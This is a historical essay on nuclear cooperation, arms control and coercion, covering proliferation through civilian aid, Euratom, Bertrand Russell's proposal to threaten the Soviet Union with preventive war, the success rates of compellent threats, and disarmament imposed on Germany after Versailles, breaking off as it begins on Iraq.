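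### Did civilian sharing spread the bomb?

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argues in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that Molotov was right. He examined civilian nuclear agreements from the second half of the twentieth century and found that countries receiving more help were more likely to start weapons programmes. They were also more likely to succeed, especially if they faced military threats. Help with reactors trains engineers and makes it easier to build a bomb later, even if nobody intends to at the start.

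In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, CIRUS, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use both peacefully but did not have to accept regular inspections. India made plutonium in the reactor and used it in a nuclear explosion in 1974, which it called peaceful.

A correlation between civilian help and weapons programmes does not show that the help caused them. A government that secretly wants a bomb has a strong reason to ask for a reactor. Most countries that received help never built a weapon. Defenders of the policy add that the United States had no monopoly to protect by the mid-1950s. If it had refused to sell, Britain, France, Canada or the Soviet Union might have supplied the same reactors with fewer conditions. By selling early, it could make inspection a normal term of trade.

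The record partly supports this defence. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all made the material for their first bombs in plants that the IAEA did not inspect, so inspection seems to have made declared civilian plants an unattractive source. But inspectors cannot take back what an engineer learned abroad, and he can use that knowledge in a secret plant. Fuhrmann's charge is therefore stronger for skills than for materials. The CIRUS deal was bad on either view, because the suppliers gave away both skills and materials and obtained only a promise in return.

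### Pooling fuel among partners

A limited form of international ownership became law in western Europe. In 1957 Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the treaty creating the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom. The treaty gave Euratom legal ownership of enriched uranium and plutonium in civilian use, a supply agency with the first option to buy nuclear materials produced in the member states, and its own inspectors.

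The members gave up less than this suggests. Whoever lawfully held the material could use it freely, and companies and governments kept their plants. The treaty also exempted material intended for defence, so France could test a bomb in 1960 and remain a full member. Members gained joint research, a common market in nuclear goods, and fuel that the United States agreed in 1958 to supply under Euratom's own inspections. Euratom never became the single European nuclear industry some of its founders wanted, because France in particular preferred to build a national one. Euratom's inspectors still work alongside the IAEA's. The member governments were already allies or close partners, so they had little fear that other members would bomb what inspection exposed.

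Half a century later the IAEA acquired a uranium bank, with a narrower purpose than Eisenhower's. Some governments say they need their own enrichment plants because a foreign supplier might cut them off for political reasons. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million towards an international reserve of reactor fuel if governments contributed another $100 million. The IAEA's board approved the reserve in 2010, and by the end of 2019 the agency held 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Ust-Kamenogorsk in Kazakhstan, roughly enough to fill one large power reactor.

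A country can buy from the bank if politics has interrupted its normal supply, it cannot get fuel elsewhere and it is complying with full IAEA safeguards. It does not have to renounce enrichment. Developing countries had feared that a bank would be used to take away their right to enrich, and the board would probably not have approved one that did. The bank is useful insurance for a country that would rather not enrich, but a guaranteed supply of reactor fuel is no substitute for centrifuges if a government wants them because they could also make bomb material.

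### Shields and locks for a rival

President Reagan's offer to share missile defences with the Soviet Union was the most generous offer of the Cold War, but also among the least believable. In 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on defences against ballistic missiles, which later became a major source of American pressure on Moscow. He repeatedly promised to share the results. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing ballistic missiles within ten years. Reagan wanted to be free to test defences during that time and deploy them afterwards, and said the Soviet Union could have them too.

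Gorbachev told Reagan that he could not take the offer seriously, because the Americans would not even share oil equipment, machine tools or dairy equipment. He wanted missile defense research confined to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without an agreement. Gorbachev's doubt was reasonable even if Reagan was sincere. A later president would have had to hand over some of the country's most advanced military technology, and Congress and the armed forces would have had strong reasons to object. If they had stopped the transfer, the Soviet Union would have faced an American missile defense after reducing its own missile force.

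The United States and the Soviet Union had more success with locks on nuclear weapons. A permissive action link is a coded device that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States began fitting these links in the early 1960s and stood to benefit if Soviet weapons were equally hard to misuse. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear of it. The Americans asked for nothing in return. Soviet engineers later developed their own locks, though it is uncertain how much they owed to American hints.

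Such a lock doesn't make a weapon more powerful, and a government can learn the principle without admitting foreigners to its weapons plants. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who compared American efforts to cooperate with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety, including efforts that failed. He found that countries can share simple technologies by exchanging information, but complex ones require close technical work and a high degree of trust, since each side may reveal sensitive details. An engineer cannot easily design a lock deep inside another country's warhead without learning how the warhead works. The transparency-security trade-off therefore applies even to a technology meant only for safety. Safety devices are not entirely neutral either, because a government with better locks may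 feel able to keep more weapons on alert.

### What governments accepted

An offer is attractive to the receiving government if

dB > C

where B is the value of what it would receive, d is its estimate of the chance that the giver will deliver, and C is what it must give up. Suppose a missile shield is worth 100 to the Soviet Union, but accepting the American terms would cost it 30. If it sees one chance in ten of delivery, the offer is worth only 10 and it refuses. A research reactor may be worth only 20, but if delivery is nearly certain and inspection costs 5, the buyer accepts.

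In 1932 C was high because the French plan would have taken control of bombers and airlines away from governments. In return the League would protect them, but that protection depended on other countries being willing to fight, and Britain and the United States had declined to promise that they would. Euratom and the early IAEA required less of governments and gave them equipment or fuel they could use soon. The Soviet Union gave up nothing to learn the idea of a coded lock, and no later American government could take that knowledge back.

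Delivering everything at once makes an offer credible, but it can leave the giver with no leverage over the receiver. Canada stopped nuclear cooperation with India after the 1974 explosion, but India kept the reactor and the plutonium. A country that needs foreign fuel every few years has a continuing reason to admit inspectors, so control has some chance of lasting without a threat of force. However, the supplier can still use its power to withhold fuel to pressure the buyer, and that power may lead the buyer to build an enrichment plant.

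The balance of power also affected what governments would accept. In Boudreaux and colleagues' account, which Hatz reviews, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The two powers could agree on limits that fell mainly on everyone else, whereas in 1946 the United States had asked the Soviet Union itself to go without the bomb. None of the offers that governments accepted after 1953 required a great power to give up a weapon it had or was determined to build.

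## Bertrand Russell's case for threatening war

The American plan of 1946 set no penalty for a government that refused to join, and Bertrand Russell wanted to add one. He was famous as a logician and as a campaigner who had gone to prison in 1918 over his opposition to the First World War. But he had never been against all wars, and he had supported the one against Hitler. By late 1945 he thought that Stalin's government was taking over the role of the Nazis, and that only a world authority with a monopoly of the major weapons could save civilisation.

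### What he proposed

Perkins distinguishes an outright attack from an ultimatum backed by a threat of war, and also asks whether Russell expected the ultimatum to work. He finds that Russell proposed an ultimatum he expected to succeed in his public statements from 1945 to 1947, and one he expected to fail in a private letter. Perkins finds no call for unconditional war, meaning an attack regardless of what the Soviet government did.

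Russell came closest to endorsing unconditional war in a September 1945 letter to his friend Gamel Brenan. He wrote that only an American war on Russia within two years, ending in an American world empire, could save the world, but added that he "should not dream of advocating" it.

In October he published an article in *Cavalcade*, a popular British magazine, proposing an armed confederation of nations. If the Soviet Union had time to think and still refused to join, he wrote, the conditions for a justifiable war would be met, and "a casus belli would not be difficult to find". Perkins reads the article as setting four such conditions: a state refuses to join and nobody can persuade it peacefully, the war is winnable without exhausting the victors, the world government is democratic, and the purpose is to make later wars less likely. Russell later traced his policy to the Soviet rejection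 of the Baruch Plan, but Lackey (1984) points out in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* that the article appeared months before the plan existed.

On 3 December 1947 Russell addressed the Royal Empire Society in London. He wanted the countries that took atomic war seriously to form an alliance, offer the Soviet Union membership on the alliance's terms, and add, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce". According to an N.Z.P.A. press report, *Single World Authority Only Possible Means of Preventing Atomic War*, he said that the alliance must be willing to coerce a recalcitrant minority, by war if necessary. The writer Harold Nicolson, who was in the audience, recalled in *Marginal Comment* (1947) that the suggestion shocked some of the liberals present and that Russell knew it had.

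Russell was already losing confidence. The previous month he had told Einstein that the only hope of peace, and a slender one, lay in frightening Russia. In February 1948 Communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and in March he again recommended the threat but offered "no opinion" on whether it would succeed. On 5 May he wrote to Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in California, that military strategists had warned him that neither air power nor atomic bombs could stop the Soviet army from reaching the Straits of Dover. He thought Soviet occupation would ruin western Europe for centuries, but wrote, "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while" (Russell, 1948). He did not think the Russians would yield without war, though he hoped he was wrong.

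His public statements after that were milder. In November 1948 he told an audience at Westminster School in London to strengthen the Western alliance so that the Russians would see they could not win a war. Someone then asked about Britain's chances of surviving another war. Russell replied that if Russia's aggressive policy continued, there were three possibilities: war before the Russians had atomic bombs, a far worse war afterwards, or submission. He considered submission unthinkable and the choice between the two wars clear. One pupil who heard this, the future chancellor of the exchequer Nigel Lawson, remembered it half a century later as a call for a nuclear attack.

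### Denials and admissions

A week after the school talk, Russell told *The Observer* that he had not urged immediate war, only readiness to use force. In 1951, answering an editor's jibe that he had once wanted to drop bombs on Moscow, he admitted that at the time of the Baruch Plan he had thought threats might induce the Russians to accept it. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported preventive atomic war "a Communist invention".

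Marseille published the 1948 letter the next year. Russell responded that he had thought a threat of war might compel the Russians to agree, which was true of his earlier speeches but not of the letter. In 1959 the BBC interviewer John Freeman asked whether he had advocated preventive war against the Soviet Union, and Russell said it was "entirely true". He explained that he had expected Moscow to give way, but that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". He claimed afterwards, and again in his 1969 autobiography, that he had forgotten his old policy when he denied it.

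Russell's biographer Ronald Clark concluded that he was trying to hide a warlike phase now that he led a peace movement. A later biographer, Ray Monk, thought he was protecting his standing with the Labour Party. Perkins defends the early denials as accurate because they concerned only an unprovoked attack. But he doesn't believe Russell's claim of forgetfulness, because Russell had described the policy in a published letter in 1951 and referred to that letter in 1953. He suspects that Russell admitted to the milder policy to draw attention away from the Marseille letter. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, more kindly suggests that Russell conceded more than he needed to out of exasperation with critics who kept raising the matter. Both explanations are guesses about Russell's motives in his eighties and nineties, but his statements are well documented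 and show that he recommended the threat and meant it.

### Does it matter that the war was conditional?

Lackey called Russell's *Cavalcade* article "a fairly straightforward call for preventive nuclear war". The article proposed an ultimatum before any attack, but Lackey thought the ultimatum demanded that the Soviet Union give up its sovereignty, which left almost no difference between conditional and unconditional war. Perkins replied that the Soviet Union would have lost only the right to arm itself and make war, and could have kept its socialism. Perkins also thought Russell was less culpable because he believed the threat would succeed, and so did not think he was recommending anything that would end in war.

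Lackey (1996), in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, rejected both points. He argued that every intention has conditions, and that a murderer who has resolved to kill the next girl he meets in a polka-dot dress is no better for thinking he is unlikely to meet one. He also thought the actual probability of war mattered more than the probability Russell imagined, especially as Russell knew very little about how Soviet leaders would react. Perkins, in *Russell and Preventive War*, answered with a distinction Russell himself had used, between whether an act is right and whether the person who does it deserves blame.

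Blitz prefers not to call Russell's policy "preventive war". He compares Russell to a police officer who threatens a suspect with the death penalty to get a confession, not a prosecutor who asks a court to impose it. Perkins thinks the comparison makes the policy sound too gentle, because Russell wanted the West to go to war if the threat failed.

Lackey is right that Russell's expectations, however sincere, are not evidence of what a threat would have achieved. But the condition mattered because it would have given Soviet leaders a choice, which separates compellence from brute force. Lackey's more damaging point is that the threat could have worked only if Stalin believed it, which would probably have required Truman to commit himself publicly and irrevocably. Truman would have been bluffing unless he made that commitment, and once he had made it, he would have had to bomb Soviet cities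 if Soviet leaders refused. Nicolson had noticed the same difficulty in 1947. He thought a peaceful country would have scruples about using the bomb, and that its adversaries would know this.

### The argument as a calculation

Russell never set out his case formally, but it needs five premises.

1. Without international control, an arms race will end in nuclear war.
2. The American monopoly gives the West leverage, and that leverage will soon expire.
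3. Faced with an ultimatum, the Soviet government will probably yield.
4. If it refuses, the war will be short and bearable.
5. The authority that results will be tolerable to live under, and it will last.

Lackey describes the reasoning as utilitarian: a small war now is less evil than an immense one later. It can be written as a comparison of expected losses. Let s be the chance that the Soviet government yields, E the loss from an early war, and N the loss from a later nuclear war. Let a be the chance of that later war if nobody makes a threat, and b the chance that it comes anyway after the Soviet government has yielded, because control breaks down. If victory in an early war would rule out a later one, making the threat is better when

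(1 − s)E + sbN < aN

The table sets N at 100 and uses invented values for the rest.

| Illustrative case | s | E | b | a | Loss from threatening | Loss from not threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's hopes in 1947 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 6 | 50 |
| Same, but Moscow is certain to refuse | 0 | 10 | – | 0.5 | 10 | 50 |
| Early war is costly, Moscow probably yields, later war is less likely | 0.8 | 60 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 16 | 20 |
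| Same, but control is more likely to break down | 0.8 | 60 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 24 | 20 |
| Early war is costly and Moscow probably refuses | 0.2 | 60 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 49 | 20 |

If an early war would do little harm and a later one is likely, the threat is worth making even if it is certain to fail. This supports Lackey's suspicion that the argument justifies the war as well as the ultimatum. It also helps explain how Russell could lose faith in Soviet compliance in 1948 and still tell Marseille that war was worthwhile. If an early war would do great harm, however, the case for the threat depends on Moscow yielding and on international control lasting afterwards.

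### Whether an arms race would end in nuclear war

Russell had a good record as a forecaster. In November 1945 he told the House of Lords that atomic bombs would become cheaper and more destructive, that a fusion bomb would follow, and that the Soviet Union would have its own atomic bomb within a few years. All of this happened, and the Soviet bomb came much sooner than General Groves had predicted. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Russo-American War Would Bring the End of Western Europe* (1947), Russell also expected Soviet leaders, once they had a store of bombs, to make demands in China, Persia, Greece and perhaps North Africa, which America would resist even at the risk of war. The Berlin and Cuban crises of the following fifteen years were fairly similar.

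But the war Russell expected has not come in more than seventy-five years. Lackey complains that even in 1959 Russell did not examine mutual deterrence, in which each side can strike back after being attacked, so neither gains by attacking first. In an April 1948 magazine article that Blitz analyses, Russell did rank an agreed division of the world as the best outcome, ahead of an early American victory, but thought it unlikely. The long peace makes it hard to defend his view that the alternatives were world government and ruin, and a lower value of a weakens his whole argument. However, the peace does not prove that the risk was small, since a dangerous gamble can succeed.

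### A monopoly that grew stronger as it ran out

Before Japan surrendered, Russell wrote that the bomb had immeasurably increased American power and that the advantage would not last long. The American monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days later, before Western governments knew of the test, Russell published an article calling on the West to insist on control while it could, "even to the point of war, if necessary".

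A country with a monopoly on atomic bombs can use it to coerce others only if it has enough bombs. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official year-by-year count. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, published higher numbers in its *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*.

| Year | Official count | NRDC count | Official total yield (megatons) |
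|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |

Both counts show a very small arsenal when Russell began to call for an ultimatum, and most of the growth came in the last two years of the monopoly. The air force could not reliably deliver even these bombs. Lackey reports that nearly half of the Strategic Air Command's bombers failed to get off the ground in exercises in 1947. In a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, in 1948, no bomber completed its mission as planned.

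The size of the stockpile was secret, so Russell could not have known it, and Lackey blames him for not allowing for his ignorance. When a member of the Westminster School audience asked why he expected a quick victory, Russell said that "some people who knew" had told him so. Six months earlier he had passed on to Marseille the strategists' advice that the West would be better placed in a few years and that the next two years were the most dangerous. This advice was a reason not to issue an ultimatum immediately. The American government would have had to wait until it had enough bombs and bombers, and hope that Soviet physicists would take longer to build a bomb than they actually did.

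### Would Moscow have yielded?

The best evidence for Russell is that Stalin was cautious when he met firm opposition. In the spring of 1946 he withdrew Soviet troops from northern Iran under American and United Nations pressure, and later that year he stopped pressing his demand for bases at the Turkish Straits. Truman afterwards claimed to have sent an ultimatum over Iran, but historians have found no record of one. Stalin also expected an oil concession from the Iranian government in return for leaving, so pressure was not his only reason for withdrawing.

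Berlin is a better test, because the confrontation was open and the United States still had its atomic monopoly. In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the road, rail and canal routes to the western sectors of the city, hoping to stop the Western powers from creating a separate West German state or to drive them out of Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain in July, and newspapers assumed they could carry atomic bombs, although these aircraft could not. Stalin did not back down then, and the blockade lasted until May 1949. By that time the Western airlift had shown that it could keep the city supplied, and a Western counter-embargo was hurting the Soviet zone.

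The monopoly therefore did not prevent a serious Soviet challenge. It may have limited the challenge, since Soviet forces never tried to shoot down the airlift's planes, but Truman was equally careful and rejected a proposal to force an armed convoy through. Each side seems to have feared war enough to avoid shooting first. Soviet restraint is poor support for Russell's case, because he was asking for a much harder concession than leaving an air route open.

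Stalin also tried to appear unimpressed by the bomb. In September 1946 he told the journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. He was partly acting, since he had already given his own bomb programme the highest priority. That effort shows that he thought he needed a bomb to be safe, and Russell's ultimatum would have required him to give up the programme.

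The American diplomat George Kennan gave another reason for doubt in the 1947 article that made "containment", the patient blocking of Soviet expansion, the name of American policy. In a passage that Blitz quotes, Kennan warned that tactless threats could put the Kremlin in a position "where it cannot afford to yield", even if common sense told it to. He thought demands should allow the Soviets to comply without too much damage to their prestige. An alliance that publicly offered membership or war would have made conceding about as humiliating as possible. Russell never addressed Kennan's concern, which Blitz regards as a weakness.

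If Stalin had yielded to a threat, he would have lost everything he stood to lose by accepting the Baruch Plan, and a great deal of prestige as well. He would also have had to trust an alliance that had just threatened to destroy him. A threat could still have worked if he thought refusal meant certain defeat, but he had a large army and reason to doubt both American resolve and American bombs. In 1947 Russell called it "highly probable" that the Soviet government would give way, but nothing in Stalin's conduct supports so high an estimate.

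### Would the war have been short?

In 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the US Air Force studied what the atomic offensive in the current American war plan would achieve. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had asked for the study. The plan, TROJAN, provided for attacks on 70 Soviet target areas in about 30 days. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues assumed that every planned bomb would reach its target, and left the chance of delivering the bombs to a separate study.

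Even on that generous assumption, the committee expected the offensive to reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, and not permanently. It might kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million. The attack would not by itself bring about surrender or critically weaken the Soviet leaders' hold on the country. It would confirm to most Soviet citizens what their government had told them about foreign powers, and make them more willing to fight.

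Harmon and colleagues also concluded that the bombing would not seriously impair the Soviet army's first advance into selected parts of western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. The army would then weaken, mainly because damage to oil refineries would leave aircraft and vehicles short of fuel. The committee could not say how soon, since that depended on Soviet stockpiles. It still considered the bomb the only means of rapidly and seriously damaging the Soviet war effort, and recommended every reasonable effort to deliver as many bombs as possible early in a war. The Joint Chiefs accepted most of this, but noted that the predictions about morale were informed opinion on a controversial subject.

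Western governments at the time estimated that the Soviet Union had 175 divisions. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista showed in *Stalin's Postwar Army Reappraised* (1982) that this number was misleading, because only about a third of the divisions were at full strength and many of the soldiers were busy with occupation duties and reconstruction. According to later Soviet figures, the armed forces had shrunk from about 11 million people in 1945 to fewer than 3 million in 1948. An invasion of western Europe might have gone less smoothly than Western planners feared. But the American army had shrunk to little more than half a million soldiers, most of them outside Europe, and the western European armies were weak.

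The United States would probably have won in the end, as Russell told Marseille, but not quickly. An early war would have killed millions of Soviet civilians and might have put much of western Europe under the Soviet occupation that Russell most wanted to avoid. Lackey suspects that the ultimatum alone could have provoked the invasion, because a government told to choose between submission and atomic attack has little reason to wait. By May 1948 Russell had heard much the same from his strategists and had himself described a ruined western Europe, so it is hard to understand how he could tell the schoolboys six months later that an early war would end "fairly swiftly".

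### An authority imposed by force

Russell thought the resulting authority would be tolerable because it would control only war and armaments, and member states could keep their own forms of government. He also thought it would last because it alone would hold the major weapons, so a state that wanted to leave could not resist it. This is a serious answer to the problem that states may stop complying once the original threat fades, since a standing authority would keep the penalty in place. At Westminster School he added that the Russians could be "re-educated" within about thirty years, after which the world might need less force to hold together.

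In the *Cavalcade* article, however, Russell admitted that his scheme was Utopian, because the United States would also have to surrender its absolute sovereignty. The Senate did not want to do so, and a victorious American government would have had even less reason to hand its bombs to a body it could not control. A successful ultimatum would therefore probably have produced an American-led alliance that inspected and policed everyone else. Some states might have found that tolerable, but it would not have been the democratic authority that Russell's conditions for a justifiable war required.

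Nicolson left Russell's lecture at the Royal Empire Society wondering who would decide which countries were good and which were bad. He wrote that no tribunal could settle this to everyone's satisfaction, and that the distinction came down to "we" and "they". Had the threat worked, the Soviet Union would have joined an authority created to restrain it, and its scientists would still have known most of what they needed to build a bomb. Sir John Anderson, who chaired the lecture and had overseen Britain's wartime atomic work, told the same audience that atomic energy no longer had any real secrets. Inspectors would have had to keep looking for a hidden programme in a country that had joined under threat of destruction, and the alliance would have had to stay willing to fight over what they found.

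### Why Washington rejected preventive war

Others shared Russell's reasoning. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, privately told the American ambassador in London that the West should demand a Soviet withdrawal from Berlin and eastern Germany and threaten to raze Soviet cities if Stalin refused. The mathematician John von Neumann, who advised the American government on weapons, reportedly said that if others wanted to bomb the Russians tomorrow, he wanted to know why not today.

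The historian Marc Trachtenberg found in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that such ideas were much more common among American officials and officers than historians had supposed, particularly in the air force. The asset was the American nuclear advantage, which many of them could see shrinking. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that America should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The State Department disowned the speech at once. A few days later the air force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to. On 1 September Truman said in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

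The Pentagon's war plan TROJAN is not evidence of a decision to start a war. Harmon's committee, which worked from the plan, described it as one for a war that Soviet aggression had forced on the United States. Some accounts, however, suggest that the Pentagon was planning a first strike. Perkins, following an earlier book, describes TROJAN as a plan for a surprise attack. Officers would have used many of the same bombers and target lists in either kind of war.

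The government gave its fullest reasons in April 1950 in NSC-68, a secret policy paper that called for large-scale rearmament. In a passage that Blitz quotes, NSC-68 said that preventive war was "generally unacceptable to Americans" and that the shock of responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". It added that even more people in other countries would doubt that the war was just, especially in western Europe after a Soviet occupation. A satisfactory international order would therefore be hard to build afterwards, and victory would settle little in the ideological conflict.

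The drafters also had a military reason. They estimated that an atomic attack alone would not make the Kremlin surrender, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Europe and Asia. It is hard to say how much the moral objection would have counted if the military prospects had been better. Trachtenberg thinks military weakness explains much of American caution in 1950 and 1951, because officials wanted to avoid a showdown until they had rearmed. He finds that they were more willing to take risks once the build-up had restored their advantage. The Eisenhower administration reconsidered preventive war in 1953 and 1954 and formally rejected it.

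In *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), George Quester tries to explain why the United States did not use its four years as the only nuclear power to stop anyone else from becoming one. He considers American moral scruples, the shortage of bombs, the Soviet army's ability to hold western Europe hostage, and the widespread belief that the monopoly would last much longer. These explanations are compatible and more convincing together than separately. Officials who expected twenty years of monopoly saw no need to hurry, and by the time they knew better the Soviet Union had tested its bomb. Moscow could also hurt American allies in Europe without atomic weapons, which reduced the advantage that the monopoly gave the United States.

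### How often military threats work

Russell made his prediction about one government at one moment, but political scientists have since counted how often threats of this general kind succeed. Todd Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011) lists 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded a change from another and threatened force if it refused. The targets complied in full in about 41 per cent of cases.

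This rate depends on what counts as a successful threat. Some targets complied only after the challenger had used substantial force, which is closer to winning a small war than to coercion. Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann did not count these cases as successes in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), and the overall rate fell to about three in ten. They also found that nuclear-armed states succeeded in about 20 per cent of their threats, compared with 32 per cent for states without nuclear weapons. They argue that nuclear weapons deter attacks well but are poor tools for forcing concessions. A government that used one to win a limited demand would suffer enormous political damage, and its target knows this.

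Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable conclusion the same year in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*. He examined 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more warheads achieved its basic goals more than half the time, while the side with fewer did so in roughly one case in six. Kroenig counts a state as successful if it defended what it already had, so his results mix deterrence with compellence. He also counts each crisis twice, once for each side, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Sechser and Fuhrmann's list leaves out pressure that was never put into words. Neither study provides much evidence about a nuclear monopoly, because Kroenig's crises all involve two nuclear powers and the only worldwide monopoly, held by the United States, lasted four years.

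Robert Art and Patrick Cronin edited *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy* (2003), a book of detailed case studies, mostly about American policy in the 1990s. Art counted about three in ten cases as successes, including Haiti, where the military rulers agreed to step down in September 1994 while American paratroops were already in the air. He counted Kosovo as a failure because Serbia gave way only after 78 days of bombing in 1999. The cases are few, and other scholars might classify some of them differently, but the success rate is close to that in the larger count.

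Governments choose when to make threats, and that choice affects all these rates. Suppose a strong state and a weak one have 100 disputes. In 50 of them, the weak state expects a threat and gives way before the strong state makes one. The strong state makes explicit threats in the other 50, and 15 succeed. A researcher who counts only explicit threats would find a success rate of 30 per cent, although the strong state got its way in 65 of the 100 disputes.

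The bias can also inflate the success rate. Suppose there are another 100 disputes in which the strong state makes no threat because it sees that one would probably fail. If it had threatened in all of them and succeeded in ten, the rate over all 150 threats would have been about 17 per cent. Russell's ultimatum belongs in this second group, because American officials considered something like it and decided against it. Its demands would also have gone far beyond most of those on Sechser's list, which include disputes over pieces of territory and the treatment of foreign citizens. A rate of about 30 per cent is therefore more likely to overstate his proposal's chances than to understate them.

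None of these counts measures how long compliance lasted. A researcher can close a case once a government has withdrawn its troops or released a prisoner. But Russell needed the Soviet government to keep admitting inspectors and refrain from building a bomb for as long as its scientists knew how to build one.

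## Disarmament imposed on defeated states

Russell wanted to coerce a victorious great power, but a defeated state is the easiest target for imposed arms control. *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992), a United Nations study, examines how victors have imposed such controls since the First World War. The Allies of 1918 and the American-led coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 both stopped well short of the enemy's capital and relied on inspectors instead.

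### Germany under the Treaty of Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles, signed in June 1919, cut the German army to 100,000 volunteers and abolished conscription and the General Staff. Germany could have no tanks, military aircraft, submarines or chemical weapons, and could make other arms only in factories the Allies approved. The limits had no end date. German delegates had offered to accept them if Germany could join the League of Nations, if other members disarmed and gave up conscription within two years, and if no foreigners supervised the process. The Allies refused to negotiate, but they wrote into the treaty that German disarmament would make possible "a general limitation of armaments of all nations". When no other country disarmed, this wording gave later German governments a lasting grievance.

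An Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, with about 400 officers and 1,000 other staff, set up its headquarters in Berlin. Smaller commissions dealt with the navy and air force. The treaty text in the US State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)* entitled commission members to go to "any point whatever in German territory" as often as they thought desirable. Germany had to supply the documents and labour the commissions asked for and pay their costs, which came to nearly 29 million gold marks.

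The military commission made more than 33,000 inspection visits. By the spring of 1922, according to press figures that Tanner quotes, Germany had destroyed nearly 6 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns and over 13,000 aircraft. Nobody could say what share of Germany's weapons this was, because the German army had demobilised and disposed of many weapons before the Allies could count them.

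German officers hid some of the rest. Inspectors found 600 concealed gun barrels in a single plant in Saxony. The commission paid informers up to 2.5 per cent of the value of what they revealed, using money the German government had to provide. General Hans von Seeckt, who led the army in the early 1920s, secretly continued the General Staff's work and trained his men to form the core of a larger force.

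The most serious evasion took place in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors could not go. The German army wanted somewhere to use forbidden weapons, and the Soviet government agreed to host it because it wanted German technology. During the 1920s German officers trained pilots at Lipetsk and set up a tank school at Kazan and a station for testing poison gas near Saratov, although the last two opened only after the inspectors had left Germany. The generals did not tell German ministers how far this cooperation went, so even a sincere chancellor could not have given the Allies a full account.

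Tanner thinks historians have exaggerated the importance of the secret cadres. Even fully mobilised, the illegally trained troops would have been fewer than France's active forces alone, and they had no heavy weapons. He considers the secret design and testing more serious, because they kept German industry from falling behind.

### How the Allies stopped enforcing the treaty

Threats worked while the Allies agreed on them. In May 1921 they sent an ultimatum from London threatening to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. The German government sped up its disarmament and by the autumn had carried out most of the terms. In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr over unpaid reparations. Germans stopped cooperating and turned to passive resistance, which halted the inspections for almost two years.

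The enforcers also wanted different things. France saw inspection as a way to keep Germany weak and hoped it would last, while Britain suspected France of trying to cripple Germany. The United States never ratified the treaty and sent no inspectors. France had four of the commission's nine votes and could usually get its way until 1923, when the Allies replaced majority voting with unanimity. That gave the British officers a veto, and the work slowed.

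After the Ruhr crisis, the commission made more than 2,000 visits during a five-month general inspection and found that Germany had complied in about 95 per cent of cases. According to the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925), the commission complained in its report of obstruction, secret arms stores and the military training of youths. The Allies used the remaining 5 per cent of cases to justify keeping troops in the Cologne area of the Rhineland past the date set for withdrawal.

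The Allies' attitude changed with the Locarno treaties of December 1925, in which Germany accepted its western frontiers. Two months later the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, still told Parliament that the commission would leave only when it had completed its task satisfactorily (Hansard 1926). But in December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported that the German army was making aircraft and poison gas in the Soviet Union and importing them. The Allies did nothing, and the commission withdrew on 31 January 1927. Time's *Momentous Transition* reported that Marshal Foch, the senior Allied soldier, had certified that Germany had fully complied, although he knew better than anyone that it had not.

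The decision was defensible, since Germany could not have attacked France in 1927, but it left nobody in charge of enforcing the terms. The League Council could order investigations by majority vote but never did. The last occupation troops left the Rhineland in 1930. Hitler reintroduced conscription in 1935, and in 1936 he sent the army into the Rhineland and met no resistance.

### Iraq and Resolution 687

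On 3 April 1991 the United Nations Security Council set binding ceasefire terms for Iraq in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and anything it could use to make a nuclear weapon, as well as the factories and laboratories used to develop and produce them. It could keep its conventional forces, so the terms were narrower than those of Versailles. Sanctions dating from the invasion of Kuwait already blocked most of Iraq's trade, and the Council promised in paragraph 22 to lift the ban on Iraqi exports once Iraq had disarmed.

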